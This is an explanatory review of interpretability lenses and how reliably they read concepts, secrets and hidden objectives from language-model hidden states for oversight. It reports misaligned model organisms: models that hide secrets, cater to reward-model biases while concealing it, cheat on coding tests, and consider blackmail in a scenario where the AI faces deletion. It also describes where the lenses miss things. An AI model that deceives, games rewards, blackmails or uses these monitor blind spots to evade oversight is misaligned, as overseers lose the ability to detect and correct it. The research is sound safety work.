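Belrose and colleagues tested whether the directions in the hidden state that most affect the tuned lens also affect the model. They searched for the direction whose removal changed the lens's output most, then repeated the search, keeping each new direction at a right angle to the earlier ones. They removed a direction by setting the state's component along it to its average value. They then removed the same directions from the model's own hidden states. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a small model, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction strongly affected the lens alone.

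The lens and the model were therefore sensitive to much the same information, as one would hope of a lens trained to predict the output. The test provides less evidence about the words in the readout, because the directions had no labels and a lens that shows "red" before the model has computed it could still rely on the same information as the model.

### Changing an answer through an intermediate concept

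On multi-step tasks, Gurnee and colleagues removed the J-lens vector for the word that names the intermediate concept. The output changed about twice as much, by KL divergence, as when they removed the logit lens's or the tuned lens's vector for the same word. All three lenses may show the same word, such as "spider", but the J-lens vector seems to be closer to the direction that the model computes with.

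They also tried swaps on 50 two-step factual prompts like the one about webs. A swap counted as successful only if the answer that fitted the new concept became the model's top answer. Swaps succeeded in 54 percent of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70 percent with each of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps along the other two lenses' vectors succeeded substantially less often in all three models.

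Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect a median of about 17 percent earlier than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model used "spider" before it had computed "8". If the vector for "ant" already contained some of "6", so that the swap inserted the answer directly, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

The Qwen replication, where swapping the answer worked better, doesn't support this conclusion. Nanda suggests that "Paris" might be roughly the sum of a "French" direction and a "capital city" direction. The model could then add the two in parallel without first working out "France", and swapping "France" would work only because it also changes the "French" part of "Paris".

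Another test on Claude is harder to explain in this way. The researchers gave the model a history of choices between A and B that ended in A, told it that the last outcome had made it either happy or sad, and asked it to repeat or switch its choice. At the end of the prompt, the J-lens showed words like "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one. When the researchers swapped these concepts, the model's choice flipped in both versions. "Switch" has no obvious connection with the letter B, so the model presumably combined it with the history to reach its answer.

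### Why many swaps fail

If a concept is available for general use, the same swap should work whatever the question. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with four countries, four months, four animals and four number words. They wrote four questions for each category, such as the capital, language and continent of a country. Replacing "France" with "China" should change all of these answers to the ones for China. Each question had 12 possible swaps, which made 192 trials.

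The expected answer came first in 76 of the 192 trials (40 percent), and in 101 (53 percent) at double strength. Most failures occurred when the original concept was only weakly present in the hidden state, as measured by the similarity between the hidden state and the J-lens vector. Countries had the strongest presence and swapped most reliably, while number words had the weakest and swapped poorly.

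The formula for the swap helps explain this, because it gives the new concept the weight that the old one had. If the lens finds only a little "seven", the swap inserts only a little "nine". The model may be using "seven" in a form that the lens vector barely captures. Gurnee and colleagues consider this possible, but also suggest that the model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space. Either way, an overseer shouldn't rely on the lens to follow small numbers.

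Failed swaps may also make the lens look worse at reading than it is. Nanda expects errors in a lens vector to harm interventions more than readouts. Ablating along a slightly wrong direction leaves part of the concept behind, and strengthening the intervention to compensate also increases the error. A word can rank first in the readout even when its vector is too inaccurate for a clean swap.

The J-lens's advantage in interventions may not hold for every model. Barez and colleagues describe J-lens vectors as useful for changing a model's behaviour and the other two lenses as mainly decoding tools. But *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a study of the language model Minerva-7B, found the J-lens more useful for reading than for intervening. Between 61 and 94 percent of the model's depth, the J-lens found 25 words the model had suppressed, while the logit lens found 21. Even this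 difference was not statistically significant, so the study is weak evidence about either use.

### The part of a concept that the lens can read

The J-space holds only a small share of the variance in hidden states, so it matters whether the model relies on that share or on the rest. To test which it relies on, Gurnee and colleagues first found concept vectors without a lens. They gave the model the prompt "Tell me about" followed by a concept, recorded the hidden state just before the reply, and subtracted the average hidden state for 100 other concepts. They then split each vector into a readable part, the best-fitting sum of 16 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The readable part held a median of only 6 to 7 percent of the variance.

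Next, they asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. Before it answered, they swapped its choice for another item in the category:

| What the researchers swapped | Trials in which the new word reached the top five |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% |
| Readable part of the concept vectors | 59% |
| Remainder | 5% |

The researchers scaled every change to the same size, so these percentages aren't shares of the concept's natural effect. Variance grows with the square of length, so a part with 6.5 percent of the variance has about a quarter of the vector's length. Scaling enlarged this readable part nearly fourfold relative to the remainder. The experiment shows that the readable part is much more effective for its size, but not that it causes most of the concept's effect at its normal size.

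The task also favors the J-lens, whose vectors are by definition directions that tend to make the model say particular words. A second experiment avoids much of this problem, because the model has to use a concept without saying it. For two-step questions, the researchers built a vector for each intermediate concept from prompts that implied it through different clues. The readable part of each vector, this time a sum of 25 J-lens vectors, accounted for roughly 10 to 15 percent of the variance. Swapping the readable part gave the expected new answer in 61 percent of 90 prompts, while swapping the remainder did so in 28 percent.

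The remainder's effect also seems to depend mostly on the readable part. Swapping the remainder succeeded 28 percent of the time, but only 6 percent when the researchers held the concept's J-lens weights at their original values. This is probably because later layers normally use the remainder to write the concept back into readable form, and holding the weights fixed prevents this.

In the naming task, the same procedure reduced the remainder's effect to zero, but that result is less informative. Near the output, the J-lens vector for "rugby" is almost the same as the direction that makes the model say "rugby", so holding the vector's weight fixed there would stop the model from saying the word, whatever route the concept had taken through the model.

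These experiments are good news for monitoring because they suggest that the small readable part matters far more than its size implies. But they cover only concepts that the vocabulary can name, in tasks where the researchers knew what the model had to work out.

### Agreement with Patchscopes

Checking whether a second method agrees with the lens is simpler than running an intervention. One such method is Patchscopes, which *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* compares with the logit lens. Researchers write a second prompt containing a placeholder, such as a list that repeats each word and ends with the placeholder. They copy a hidden state from the original run into the placeholder's position and let the model continue. If the state carries "Canberra", the model should write "Canberra". Because the model's remaining layers decode the state, Patchscopes can recover information that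 no single matrix would reveal.

The logit lens and Patchscopes agreed on 75.6 percent of reasoning steps at middle depth and 74.7 percent at the final layer. The logit lens found the answer when Patchscopes didn't in 0.0 percent of steps at middle depth and 1.5 percent at the final layer, so the paper reasonably calls the logit lens conservative.

These results provide little evidence about hidden intentions. The comparison looked at correct answers to questions, so the researchers knew which token to look for, and the model was usually about to write it. A plan to mislead has no agreed token, and writing it out could expose the plan. Two methods could agree on every answer and both miss the plan. Steps at which neither method finds anything also count as agreement, even if both missed something there.

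The paper adds a causal test that subtracts a multiple of the hidden state's component along the answer's direction in the output matrix. It tries multiples of 1, 3, 5 and 10 and reports whichever changes the answer's probability most. A multiple of 1 removes the component, but a multiple of 10 replaces it with −9 times its original value, which pushes the model away from the answer. Close to the output, the subtraction also lowers the answer's score almost automatically. The test therefore can't establish that the model was using the answer when the lens first showed it.

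### A word that appears and a word that is missing

If a word appears in the readout and swapping it produces the predicted new answer, that is strong evidence that the model uses the concept on that prompt. It isn't conclusive, because an intervention can work through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, cites earlier work on such "dormant pathways". This risk is one reason to require both results, since the word's appearance before the swap shows that the direction was already active.

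A word's absence from the projection is much weaker evidence. In Olmo, the state at layer 24 already determined which letter the model would choose, but the projected score of that letter rose most at layers 26 and 29. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore call negative results from vocabulary projection in earlier layers "uninformative". A hidden state may promote a word in a form that the projection doesn't decode.

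Nadaf compared steering with the logit lens on 12 tasks, such as giving the opposite of a word, in six models. To steer a model to perform a task, he took the average difference between its hidden states with and without worked examples, and added it to the hidden states for new prompts. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked more than 10 percent of the time, although the logit lens had the right answer in its top ten in no more than 10 percent of cases at any layer. A small trained classifier could find the answer in five of those 10. The lens showed the answer when steering failed in only three of the 72 combinations.

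The comparison has a weakness, because Nadaf read the hidden states without the added vector, when the model may not have computed the answer. However, in Llama and Gemma, the readouts on these tasks barely changed even when he added the vector and it worked. The logit lens therefore missed something that affected the output, though Nadaf didn't test whether the J-lens would have detected it.

An intervention that changes nothing is also weak evidence that the model ignores a concept. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, repeated the J-lens experiments on an ordinary Qwen model and two looped models, which run the same layers several times. In one test, removing a single direction had no effect, but removing ten did. One looped model, Ouro-2.6B, runs its 48 layers four times and tends to rebuild a concept on each pass, so removing the concept works only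 if the researchers keep removing it on every remaining pass.

An example with invented rates shows how unequal these kinds of evidence can be. Suppose a model uses a concept in 10 percent of cases. The lens shows the concept's word in 60 percent of those cases and in 5 percent of the others. When the word appears, a swap succeeds half the time if the model uses the concept and 2 percent of the time if it doesn't.

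| Result | Chance that the model uses the concept |
|---|---|
| No word | 4% |
| Word, swap fails | 40% |
| Word, no swap tried | 57% |
| Word, swap succeeds | 97% |

If the lens showed the word in only 20 percent of the cases where the model uses the concept, a missing word would lower the chance that the model is using the concept only from 10 to 9 percent. Hidden plans may be closer to this case, but nobody knows how often the lens would show a word that reveals one.

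The swap test is also easier to apply to facts than to suspicious words. An overseer who replaces "spider" with "ant" can predict the model's new answer, but one who sees "fake" has to decide what to replace it with and how the model's behaviour should then change. Gurnee and colleagues removed words linked to evaluation awareness and saw behaviour change, but a removal doesn't let an overseer predict a specific answer. An overseer can run either test only after the lens has shown a suspicious word, so neither helps with cases that the lens misses.

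## Concepts with no single-token name

A lens can list only single tokens, so the J-lens showed "blackmail" as "black", and "photosynthesis" appears as "phot". Barez and colleagues describe this as one of the limits shared by the logit lens, the tuned lens and the J-lens.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that in the blackmail scenario, the J-lens also showed "ext", probably the start of "extort". In the same paper, "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, appears as "prompt" and "injection". Some abstract concepts may be spread so thinly over many tokens that none of them ranks high. In *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, Nanda notes that many models also split numbers into digits, though they probably have a direction for twenty-two. A "2" in the readout could stand for 2, 22 or 250.

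An overseer can run each watched word through the model's tokenizer to find the ones that split into several tokens, which the lens can't show as single entries. If "blackmail" splits into "black" and "mail", watching for "black" alone brings false alarms, but requiring both may miss real cases, because "mail" usually becomes likely only once the model has written "black". The list also has to cover more than one language. In a Qwen model, Nanda and his collaborators found Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean" on ambiguous sentences, which an English list would miss.

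Gurnee and colleagues tested how concept length affects the J-lens, using 126 multi-step prompts whose intermediate concepts had one to four tokens. The J-lens often ranked single-token concepts in its top ten, but its success rate fell sharply as the concepts grew longer. Averaging the scores of a concept's tokens didn't help. In a test on 112 pairs, 53 of which had single-token names, swaps also failed more often for longer concepts. Another method, the template lens, identified the longer concepts about as well as the short ones, so the model did represent them.

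### The template lens

The J-lens is hard to extend to whole words. To measure how a nudge affects the chance of "blackmail", researchers would have to make the model write "black", then measure the effect on "mail", and repeat this for every other word. The template lens instead starts from examples of hidden states just before a word.

Gurnee and colleagues listed about 12,700 common words. For each word, Claude wrote short passages that stopped just before the word would naturally come and never used it. The researchers ran the model on these passages and averaged the hidden states at the last position. They then centered this average, μ_w, by subtracting the average for the other words, μ, and whitened the result:

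t_w = (Σ + λI)^(−1) (μ_w − μ)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states, and λ is a small number that keeps the inversion stable. A word's score is the dot product of t_w with the hidden state.

Whitening gives less weight to directions that vary a lot regardless of the word. Suppose the centered average for "blackmail" is (10, 2), and the two numbers vary independently, with variances of 100 and 1. If λ is negligible, whitening gives (0.1, 2). A difference of 10 is ordinary for the first number, so the lens relies mostly on the second.

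In the blackmail scenario, the template lens showed "blackmail" where the J-lens had shown "black". The template lens vectors can also be used to swap concepts. When the researchers replaced the "Tchaikovsky" vector with the "Beethoven" vector in a question about the composer of *Swan Lake*, the model's answer changed from "Russian" to "German".

Like the tuned lens, the template lens sometimes shows the answer too early, because both are linear predictors of what the model will say. An early "blackmail" may therefore mean only that the model is likely to say the word later. Near the output, the template lens is less reliable than the J-lens. When the model's next word was in the template vocabulary, the lens ranked it in the top ten only 67 percent of the time. The researchers also removed a few words from the vocabulary because they ranked high on many transcripts with no apparent relevance.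 This is workable for research, but a monitor using the lens can't check for the removed words.

A template lens takes a few hundred runs of the model per word, and its vocabulary has to be chosen beforehand. The template lens for Qwen3.6-27B in *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* has 13,174 entries, including "ice cream" and "New Zealand", and a larger version adds 557 phrases. The fixed vocabulary is a serious drawback for finding a concept that nobody thought to list, but less of one for a keyword monitor, since the overseer has to choose a list anyway and can add "blackmail" to it.

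### The oracle lens

The oracle lens, from the same paper, doesn't need a fixed list. Researchers first train a reconstructor, a model that turns any phrase into an approximate template vector, and freeze it. They break hidden states down into phrase vectors and train a second model, the oracle, to name the phrases given the hidden state. They then use reinforcement learning to reward the oracle for phrases whose vectors, added together with nonnegative weights, rebuild as much of the state as possible.

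On Claude Haiku 4.5, the phrases explained an average of 31 percent of the whitened variance, which counts every direction about equally. More than two thirds remained unexplained, so a missing phrase is weak evidence that the concept is absent. The 31 percent figure isn't comparable with the J-space's share of at most 10 percent, which is of ordinary variance.

The phrases are much easier to interpret than fragments. At the sign-off of an email in the blackmail scenario, the oracle gave "blackmail him by revealing" and "personal leverage over him". At most positions it predicted the upcoming text, but at periods, line breaks and similar boundaries it often gave what looked like a comment on the situation. At the timestamp of an email announcing that the AI system would be wiped, it gave "This would be equivalent to my own deletion", although the model's own continuations from that point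 contained nothing similar.

However, a fluent phrase may come from the oracle's own knowledge of language. Karvonen, Luick and Nanda (2026) report that activation oracles, a related kind of trained reader, hallucinate and give vague answers. Activation oracles can also be hard to evaluate because they may reconstruct the surrounding text and base their answers on that. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the oracle lens invents less than a natural language autoencoder because the frozen reconstructor can't adapt to invented content, but they haven't measured this.

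Public versions for Qwen3.6-27B explain less of the hidden state. *Oracle Lens*, by the developer agu18dec, reports that the main version explains 18.3 percent. The method that produced its training labels sets a ceiling of 48.3 percent. Doubling the labels to 200,000 gave 17.9 percent, so more data of the same kind is unlikely to close the gap. In *Oracle Lens (AO)*, reinforcement learning raised the share from 12.0 to 15.5 percent.

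*What one activation says about a silent bug* (2026) tested an oracle lens on faulty code, reading one hidden state at the end of each file. The lens scored 0.40 on bugs that cause crashes and zero on bugs that produce a wrong value, after subtracting its score on matched correct code. The false alarm rate was 0.005, but the test included only 24 correct files. A monitor like this would raise few alarms and miss whole classes of problem.

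### Concept Lens

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) introduces Concept Lens, which has the model under study complete the fragments itself, without the fixed list or the trained oracle. For example, when a prompt asks about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light, the model has to work out "black hole" before it can answer "event horizon", and the J-lens shows "black" at rank 8.

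Concept Lens first takes possible opening tokens for a concept's name from the top 100 of the J-lens or R-lens readout. It then gives the model the original prompt with one of these tokens and has it complete the name, up to four tokens long. It keeps at most 25 candidates per layer.

The method then computes a vector for each candidate. It puts the candidate into a fixed text that asks the model to remember the concept and continues with "The capital of France is Paris." It subtracts the usual values from the hidden states over this sentence and takes a weighted average. Because the sentence is always the same, what remains should come from the candidate. Finally, the method converts the vector to the layer being read and ranks the candidate alongside all vocabulary tokens by how closely each one's direction matches the hidden state.

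To test the vectors, the researchers took 500 single-token words and split each into two pieces for the model to process, such as "air" and "port". The resulting vector was closest to the original word's J-lens vector in 98.0 to 99.8 percent of cases. Vectors built directly from the fragments did so in at most 66.8 percent.

The main test used 2,400 prompts, each requiring an unstated concept of two to four tokens. A concept counted as proposed if it was a candidate at any layer in the model's middle band, and as found if it reached the top ten at any of those layers. All figures are percentages:

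| Model | Proposed, J-lens version | Found, J-lens version | Proposed, R-lens version | Found, R-lens version | Found, template lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.2 | 44.3 | 63.6 | 61.9 | 19.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 40.4 | 37.4 | 60.8 | 52.6 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3 14B | 41.6 | 31.5 | 65.6 | 55.7 | 21.0 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 30.1 | 23.1 | 43.0 | 40.3 | 21.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.4 | 46.5 | 75.5 | 61.8 | 23.5 |

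On average, the J-lens version of Concept Lens found 36.6 percent of the concepts, the R-lens version 54.5 percent and the template lens 21.7 percent. Randomly shuffled rankings found less than 0.1 percent. The template lens did poorly mainly because its 38,400 entries included only 25.7 percent of the concepts. When the researchers added the right concept to every candidate list, Concept Lens found 80 to 99 percent and the template lens 67 to 81 percent. This comparison is still tilted toward Concept Lens because its candidate lists contained far fewer competing phrases.

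The original prompt supplies many of the candidates. Even without an opening token from a lens, the R-lens version found 41 to 55 percent of the concepts, and on Qwen3.6 27B it did better without the token than with it. These prompts are riddles whose text points to the concept, but a hidden plan may leave no such clues, in which case the model might never propose it.

Concept Lens's ranking depends on the hidden state. The researchers took pairs of prompts for which the method had already proposed both concepts, then swapped the hidden states while keeping the candidates fixed. The share of concepts ranked in the top ten fell from 60–87 percent to 1–10 percent. But on three of the five models, a ranking based only on how likely the model was to write each candidate, without access to the inspected hidden state, came within 2 to 4 points of Concept Lens. Concept Lens also had an advantage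 in this comparison because it could use its best layer for each prompt, while the text-based ranking had only one score.

Interventions provide further evidence that the vectors capture the concepts. Swapping one concept for another brought the new answer into the top ten and pushed the old one out in 16 to 59 percent of trials, compared with 1 to 10 percent for the template lens. Gurnee and colleagues, however, had found that template swaps worked well even for long concepts. The two teams used different models and swap formulas, so the template lens's weak result here may not apply to template lenses in general.

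How well a monitor works depends a good deal on the layer it reads and the wording of the prompt. When Gong and colleagues read only layer 44 of Qwen3.6 27B, the J-lens version found 1.1 percent of the concepts and the R-lens version found 2.8 percent. The output of a public oracle lens at the same layer mentioned 2.2 percent. Layer 44 is just before the layers where the concepts' first tokens usually become readable. When the researchers reworded some of the prompts as questions or instructions, the J-lens version found at most 4.2 percent on Qwen3 14B.

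The costs also differ widely. For Qwen3.6 27B, with a J-lens already fitted, the researchers report these figures, in hours on an A100 graphics processor:

| Method | Layers | Preparation | Time per reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Lens | 52 | at most 0.1 hours | 4.4 seconds |
| Template lens | 52 | 20–30 hours and $1,500–2,000 in API fees | 0.56 seconds |
| Oracle lens | 1 | an estimated 2,000–4,000 hours | 5.1 seconds |

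Concept Lens takes 4.4 seconds per position, so reading a 1,000-token transcript one position at a time would take over an hour. This makes it better suited to examining a few suspicious positions than to running all the time.

Concept Lens can still reveal information missing from the model's answer. Llama 3.1 8B answered "Noor is the youngest" to two versions of a puzzle, one of which contradicted itself. Concept Lens gave "contradiction between the statements" for the contradictory version and "youngest person" for the other. The researchers selected this example and a few others, so it doesn't indicate how often such differences are visible.

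### A list of words has no grammar

Even a lens that could name every concept would leave out how the concepts are related. Suppose the readout contains "user", "deceive" and "refuse". The model may be planning to deceive the user, it may suspect the user of deceiving it, or it may be refusing to help the user deceive someone else. All three could give the same sum of J-lens vectors, such as

h ≈ 2 v_user + 3 v_deceive + v_refuse

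Adding the terms in a different order gives the same sum, and nothing in this sum indicates who deceives whom. The model needs that information to respond sensibly. Gurnee and colleagues think the model may assign roles to concepts or combine them into relations that the J-lens can't show.

A keyword monitor would raise the same alarm in all three cases. Suppose that in 100,000 conversations the model refuses to help with a deception 1,000 times, suspects the user 500 times and plans to deceive the user 5 times. If the three words appear equally strongly in all of these cases, the monitor raises 1,505 alarms, of which 5 are correct. A stricter threshold doesn't help, because it removes correct and false alarms at the same rate. A reader can usually identify the refusals from the transcript, but may not be able to tell a plan from a suspicion if the model has written neither down.

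Phrases can express some of the grammatical relations that single tokens leave out. "Blackmail him by revealing" names an action, a victim and a means, but not the person acting. Concept Lens also has the model read each candidate phrase in order, so "black hole" and "hole black" can get different vectors, whereas summing the token vectors gives the same result for both. However, Concept Lens's four-token limit leaves little room to state fully who is deceiving whom.

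A phrase vector may also capture the kind of event better than its participants. According to *thinkies v3*, a public collection of about 1.6 million phrase vectors for Qwen3.6-27B, the nearest neighbors of "euthanizing a puppy" are mostly phrases about violence against many kinds of defenseless victim. The paired tests by Gong and colleagues don't show whether phrase vectors can distinguish who did what to whom, because the two prompts in each pair involve different concepts. A better test would pair a prompt in which Anna deceives Ben with one in which Ben deceives Anna, and check whether the lens ranks the right phrase first for each.

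## Secrets and hidden objectives the model does not state

Some concepts are missing from a readout because the vocabulary has no token for them. Other concepts have ordinary names, but the model has been trained not to state them. The model must still represent such a concept to act on it, so a lens might reveal it. Researchers can test this with model organisms, which are models they have trained to keep a known secret.

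### Twenty models with one secret word each

In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, an open chat model from Google, to play a guessing game like Taboo. Each version gives hints about one secret word, such as "smile", without writing the word or confirming a correct guess. The training conversations don't contain the word either, so the model has to infer it from the hints in them.

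The researchers gave each model the same ten prompts and applied the logit lens at layer 32 of 42. They averaged each token's probability over every position in the response and dropped tokens that appeared in the response. Their guess was the remaining token with the highest average probability, or the top five. They also tried an SAE at the same layer and several black-box methods, which use only the model's input and output text.

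Pass@10 is the share of models for which at least one of the ten responses led to the right word. The 10 refers to the number of responses, not to ranks in the readout. Majority@10 is the share of models for which the most frequent guess was right, and accuracy is the success rate over all prompts and models.

| Method | Pass@10 | Majority@10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for the word | 0% | 0% | 0% |
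| Adversarial prompts | 17.5% | 0% | 2.4% |
| Starting the reply with "My secret word is" | 15% | 0% | 2% |
| The same, after three turns of the game | 70% | 60% | 57.5% |
| Another model guesses from the hints | 95% | 80% | 54.5% |
| Logit lens, top word | 35% | 25% | 16.5% |
| Logit lens, top five words | 75% | 20% | 35% |
| SAE, top feature | 35% | 10% | 12% |
| SAE, top five features | 55% | 10% | 35% |

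The lens found words that the models wouldn't reveal when asked, but a second model that read the hints did far better with the same number of guesses. Cywiński and colleagues argue that this wouldn't work on a model concealing an objective, because it has no reason to give hints. They are probably right, but that also means the game can't show whether a lens finds anything a careful reader would miss.

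Taking five words instead of one raised Pass@10 from 35 to 75 percent, while Majority@10 fell from 25 to 20 percent. So the secret was often on the lists but didn't stand out from the other candidates. Someone playing Taboo can check up to 50 candidates against the correct answer, which nobody has for a hidden plan.

The setup favors the lens in other ways too. Every secret is a single token. The model needs the same word for every hint, so averaging over the whole response strengthens the signal, whereas a plan to deceive might matter at only one token, such as a comma. The probability of the secret also tended to peak at words like "a" and "the", which a noun can follow, and the logit lens is good at showing possible next words. The researchers chose layer 32 because the secret often appeared there, which an overseer couldn't have known.

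### A hidden instruction and a user's gender

Later in the year, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) added two kinds of secret that are harder to put into one word. One model, based on Llama 3.3 70B, obeys instructions written in Base64, a code that turns text into strings of letters and digits. Given the code for "deliver your message as a telegram", it answers in telegram style but never reveals the instruction. Another, based on Gemma 2 9B, has learned from examples that its user is a woman (or, in a second version, a man). It tailors its advice to that gender but denies knowing it. The paper also added new Taboo models for "gold", "moon" and "flag".

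The auditor was a smaller model. Its input was one prompt, one response, the output of the method under test and the kind of secret to look for. Scores for the word and the gender are percentages of correct guesses, so chance is 50 for gender. For the instruction, the auditor had five guesses, and the score is the best guess's similarity to the real instruction, from 0 to 100. The "ordinary" columns use everyday prompts, or requests for a hint for Taboo. The "direct" columns use prompts that demand the secret.

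| Added information | Word, ordinary | Word, direct | Instruction, ordinary | Instruction, direct | Gender, ordinary | Gender, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.1 | 1.1 | 23.7 | 13.4 | 51.8 | 50.5 |
| Logit lens words | 84.0 | 4.1 | 18.5 | 21.4 | 68.2 | 66.2 |
| Words with the most similar input vectors | 85.1 | 2.8 | 48.8 | 52.2 | 55.7 | 57.9 |
| SAE feature descriptions | 62.4 | 1.4 | 19.9 | 26.3 | 85.4 | 87.0 |
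| Completion of a reply begun for the model | – | 4.3 | – | 95.9 | – | 95.5 |
| Model writes the user's next message | – | 7.2 | – | 96.8 | – | 97.7 |

On ordinary prompts, the logit lens doubled the auditor's success with the secret word and helped somewhat with gender, but it made guesses about the instruction worse. This may be because the logit lens favors words that could come next, while an instruction to write a telegram shapes the whole answer even though the instruction's own words are unlikely to appear in it. Comparing the hidden state with the model's input embeddings worked much better for the instruction. For gender, the best aid was SAE feature descriptions, which can cover a broad theme that no single word captures.

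When the prompts demanded the secret, the logit lens still did better than asking the model directly, adding random noise to its hidden states, or showing it many examples of assistants that reveal secrets. But it did much worse than two other methods. Beginning the reply with a phrase like "My secret is:" exposed the instruction and the gender almost every time, and so did having the model write the user's side of the conversation. Only the Taboo word was hard to extract with every method, apparently because training had strongly suppressed that English token. Asking for it in another language helped.

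The fall from 84.0 to 4.1 on the secret word matters more for monitoring than which method scored better. A model can write "I can't tell you that" without using the word "gold", so its hidden states often don't encode the word. The secret is then stored only in the weights, where a lens applied to hidden states can't detect it. With gender, however, the lens helped about as much when the model refused as when it gave ordinary advice. An overseer therefore can't assume that interrogating a model will, or won't, make its secret appear in the readout.

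Having the model complete a prepared reply also isn't a substitute for a monitor, because somebody has to suspect a secret and run a separate query to look for it, while a lens can run on every conversation. The ordinary prompts are closer to monitoring, but even there the auditor knew that a secret existed and what kind it was.

In a control experiment, the auditor received readouts from the original Gemma, which had no secret word, and its success at Taboo fell from 42.1 to 19.4 percent. This confirms that the useful signal came from the secret-keeping models. It also shows that an irrelevant list of words can lower the auditor's success, because the auditor tries to interpret it.

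The Taboo scores also depend on whether the training data includes unrelated chat. For the later study, Cywiński and colleagues used ten times as much unrelated chat as secret-related material. They report that leaving out the chat in an earlier draft made methods that read the model's internals "unrealistically effective" on Taboo. The first 20 models were trained on game conversations, so their lens scores may be too high for the same reason.

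### "Reward" and "bias" on a multiplication problem

An objective is more like a standing tendency than a fact. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes tests of the J-lens on two models with misaligned objectives, both built by other teams. Marks and colleagues trained one to believe that reward models, the systems that grade answers during training, have exploitable biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. It learned to cater to these biases and to hide this aim from users.

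Gurnee and colleagues gave the misaligned model three kinds of prompt: some unrelated to the biases ("What is 17 times 23?"), some that touched on one of them (a request for a banana bread recipe), and some that asked the model about itself. They checked whether "reward" or "bias" was among the top 25 words in the middle layers at the start of each response. With the J-lens, the words appeared consistently on all three kinds of prompt, most often on those that touched on a bias. They never appeared in a comparison model without the objective. The logit lens showed neither word in the misaligned model at the same positions.

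This difference is striking because the two lenses often agree in later layers, and the signal doesn't depend on the prompt mentioning anything suspicious. But the researchers knew to count two words, "reward" and "bias". Most of the other top words were ordinary for that position, such as "assistant", "chat" and "bot". An overseer who noticed "reward" and "bias" would have a reason to investigate, but couldn't infer from them that the model puts chocolate in recipes to please a grader.

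The consistency also limits how the signal could be used. A monitor that flagged "reward" would raise an alarm even when the model is multiplying two numbers and not catering to any bias. The result therefore better supports using the J-lens to screen a model before release, as Gurnee and colleagues suggest, than to catch individual bad actions.

### Deceptive intent or a recently learned topic?

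The other model comes from MacDiarmid and colleagues, who taught it to cheat on programming tasks. They first fine-tuned it on synthetic documents describing specific ways to cheat. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks, during which it learned to cheat often and became misaligned more broadly. Safety training later removed part of the misalignment.

Gurnee and colleagues compared the model after each of the three stages with one that had skipped them all. They used 40 ordinary coding prompts, half asking for a function for the user's own system and half showing a test that the code had to pass. They counted how often words such as "fake", "trick", "fraud" and "secretly" reached the top ten in the middle layers. On a request for a credit card number validator, with the reply forced to begin with "I", the comparison model's readout included "code", "request" and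 "prompt". The readouts from the other three models included "fake", "secretly", "fraud" and "hidden".

The same pattern held over all 40 prompts. It was strongest at the forced "I" and weaker when averaged over the first 20 tokens the model wrote by itself. The pattern was almost absent in the comparison model. However, the words were already common after training on the documents alone, before the model had practiced cheating in reinforcement learning.

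Gurnee and colleagues describe such a readout as a representation of deceptive intent. But a model that has just been trained on documents about cheating in code might associate any coding request with cheating, whether or not it plans to cheat.

Words decoded from a fine-tuned model's hidden states may reflect the topic of its training rather than a hidden objective. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 model organisms, including Taboo models and models that had learned false facts from synthetic documents. For each one, they ran the original and fine-tuned models on random web text, averaged the difference between their hidden states at the first five tokens, and decoded it with the logit lens and Patchscopes. Depending on the type and size of model, 20 to 80 percent of the top 20 Patchscopes words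 related to the fine-tuning topic. A model that had learned false facts about baking cakes gave "Culinary" on text unrelated to cooking, but this doesn't show that it had any intentions about cakes.

They think the model overfits. If every training example concerns cakes, the model can lower its loss by representing cakes all the time. When they restored the original model's values along this one direction, predictions got worse on the fine-tuning documents in all three models tested, but better on ordinary text in two of them. Mixing in ordinary text during fine-tuning weakened the traces substantially, even at one part in ten. An AI agent had been able to name the topic of most models from the traces, but it could no longer do so reliably when the mix was equal parts.

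The deception words don't fit this explanation perfectly. They were absent on prompts unrelated to coding, while the cake words appeared on random text. The deception words also became more frequent during reinforcement learning, which rewarded cheating and added no new documents. Neither point rules the explanation out. The documents were about cheating in code, so a learned association would also show up mainly on coding prompts, and practice at cheating would keep the topic active. The two kinds of trace may also differ in strength, because Minder and colleagues decoded a difference between two models, while the J-lens reads one model's state directly.

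After training on the documents alone, it seems safer to read the words as signs of a recently learned topic than of intent. After the later stages, they probably reflect both. A more direct test would train a model on documents that describe the same tricks as something other systems do and this one refuses to do. If "secretly" still appeared at "I", it would not be a sign of intent. The same objection applies to "reward" and "bias", since the comparison model there hadn't learned about biased reward models either. Until someone runs such a test, an overseer can't rule out that an honest model fine-tuned to detect fraud would produce the same words.

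The size of the signal also depends on how researchers trained the model. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) gave small models one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of bringing up submarines in military contexts. They adjusted seven training methods so that each quirk showed up in the model's behavior about equally often. Even so, the share of probability that the logit lens and the J-lens gave to relevant words varied widely between methods, and a method that made one quirk easy to read could make another hard to read.

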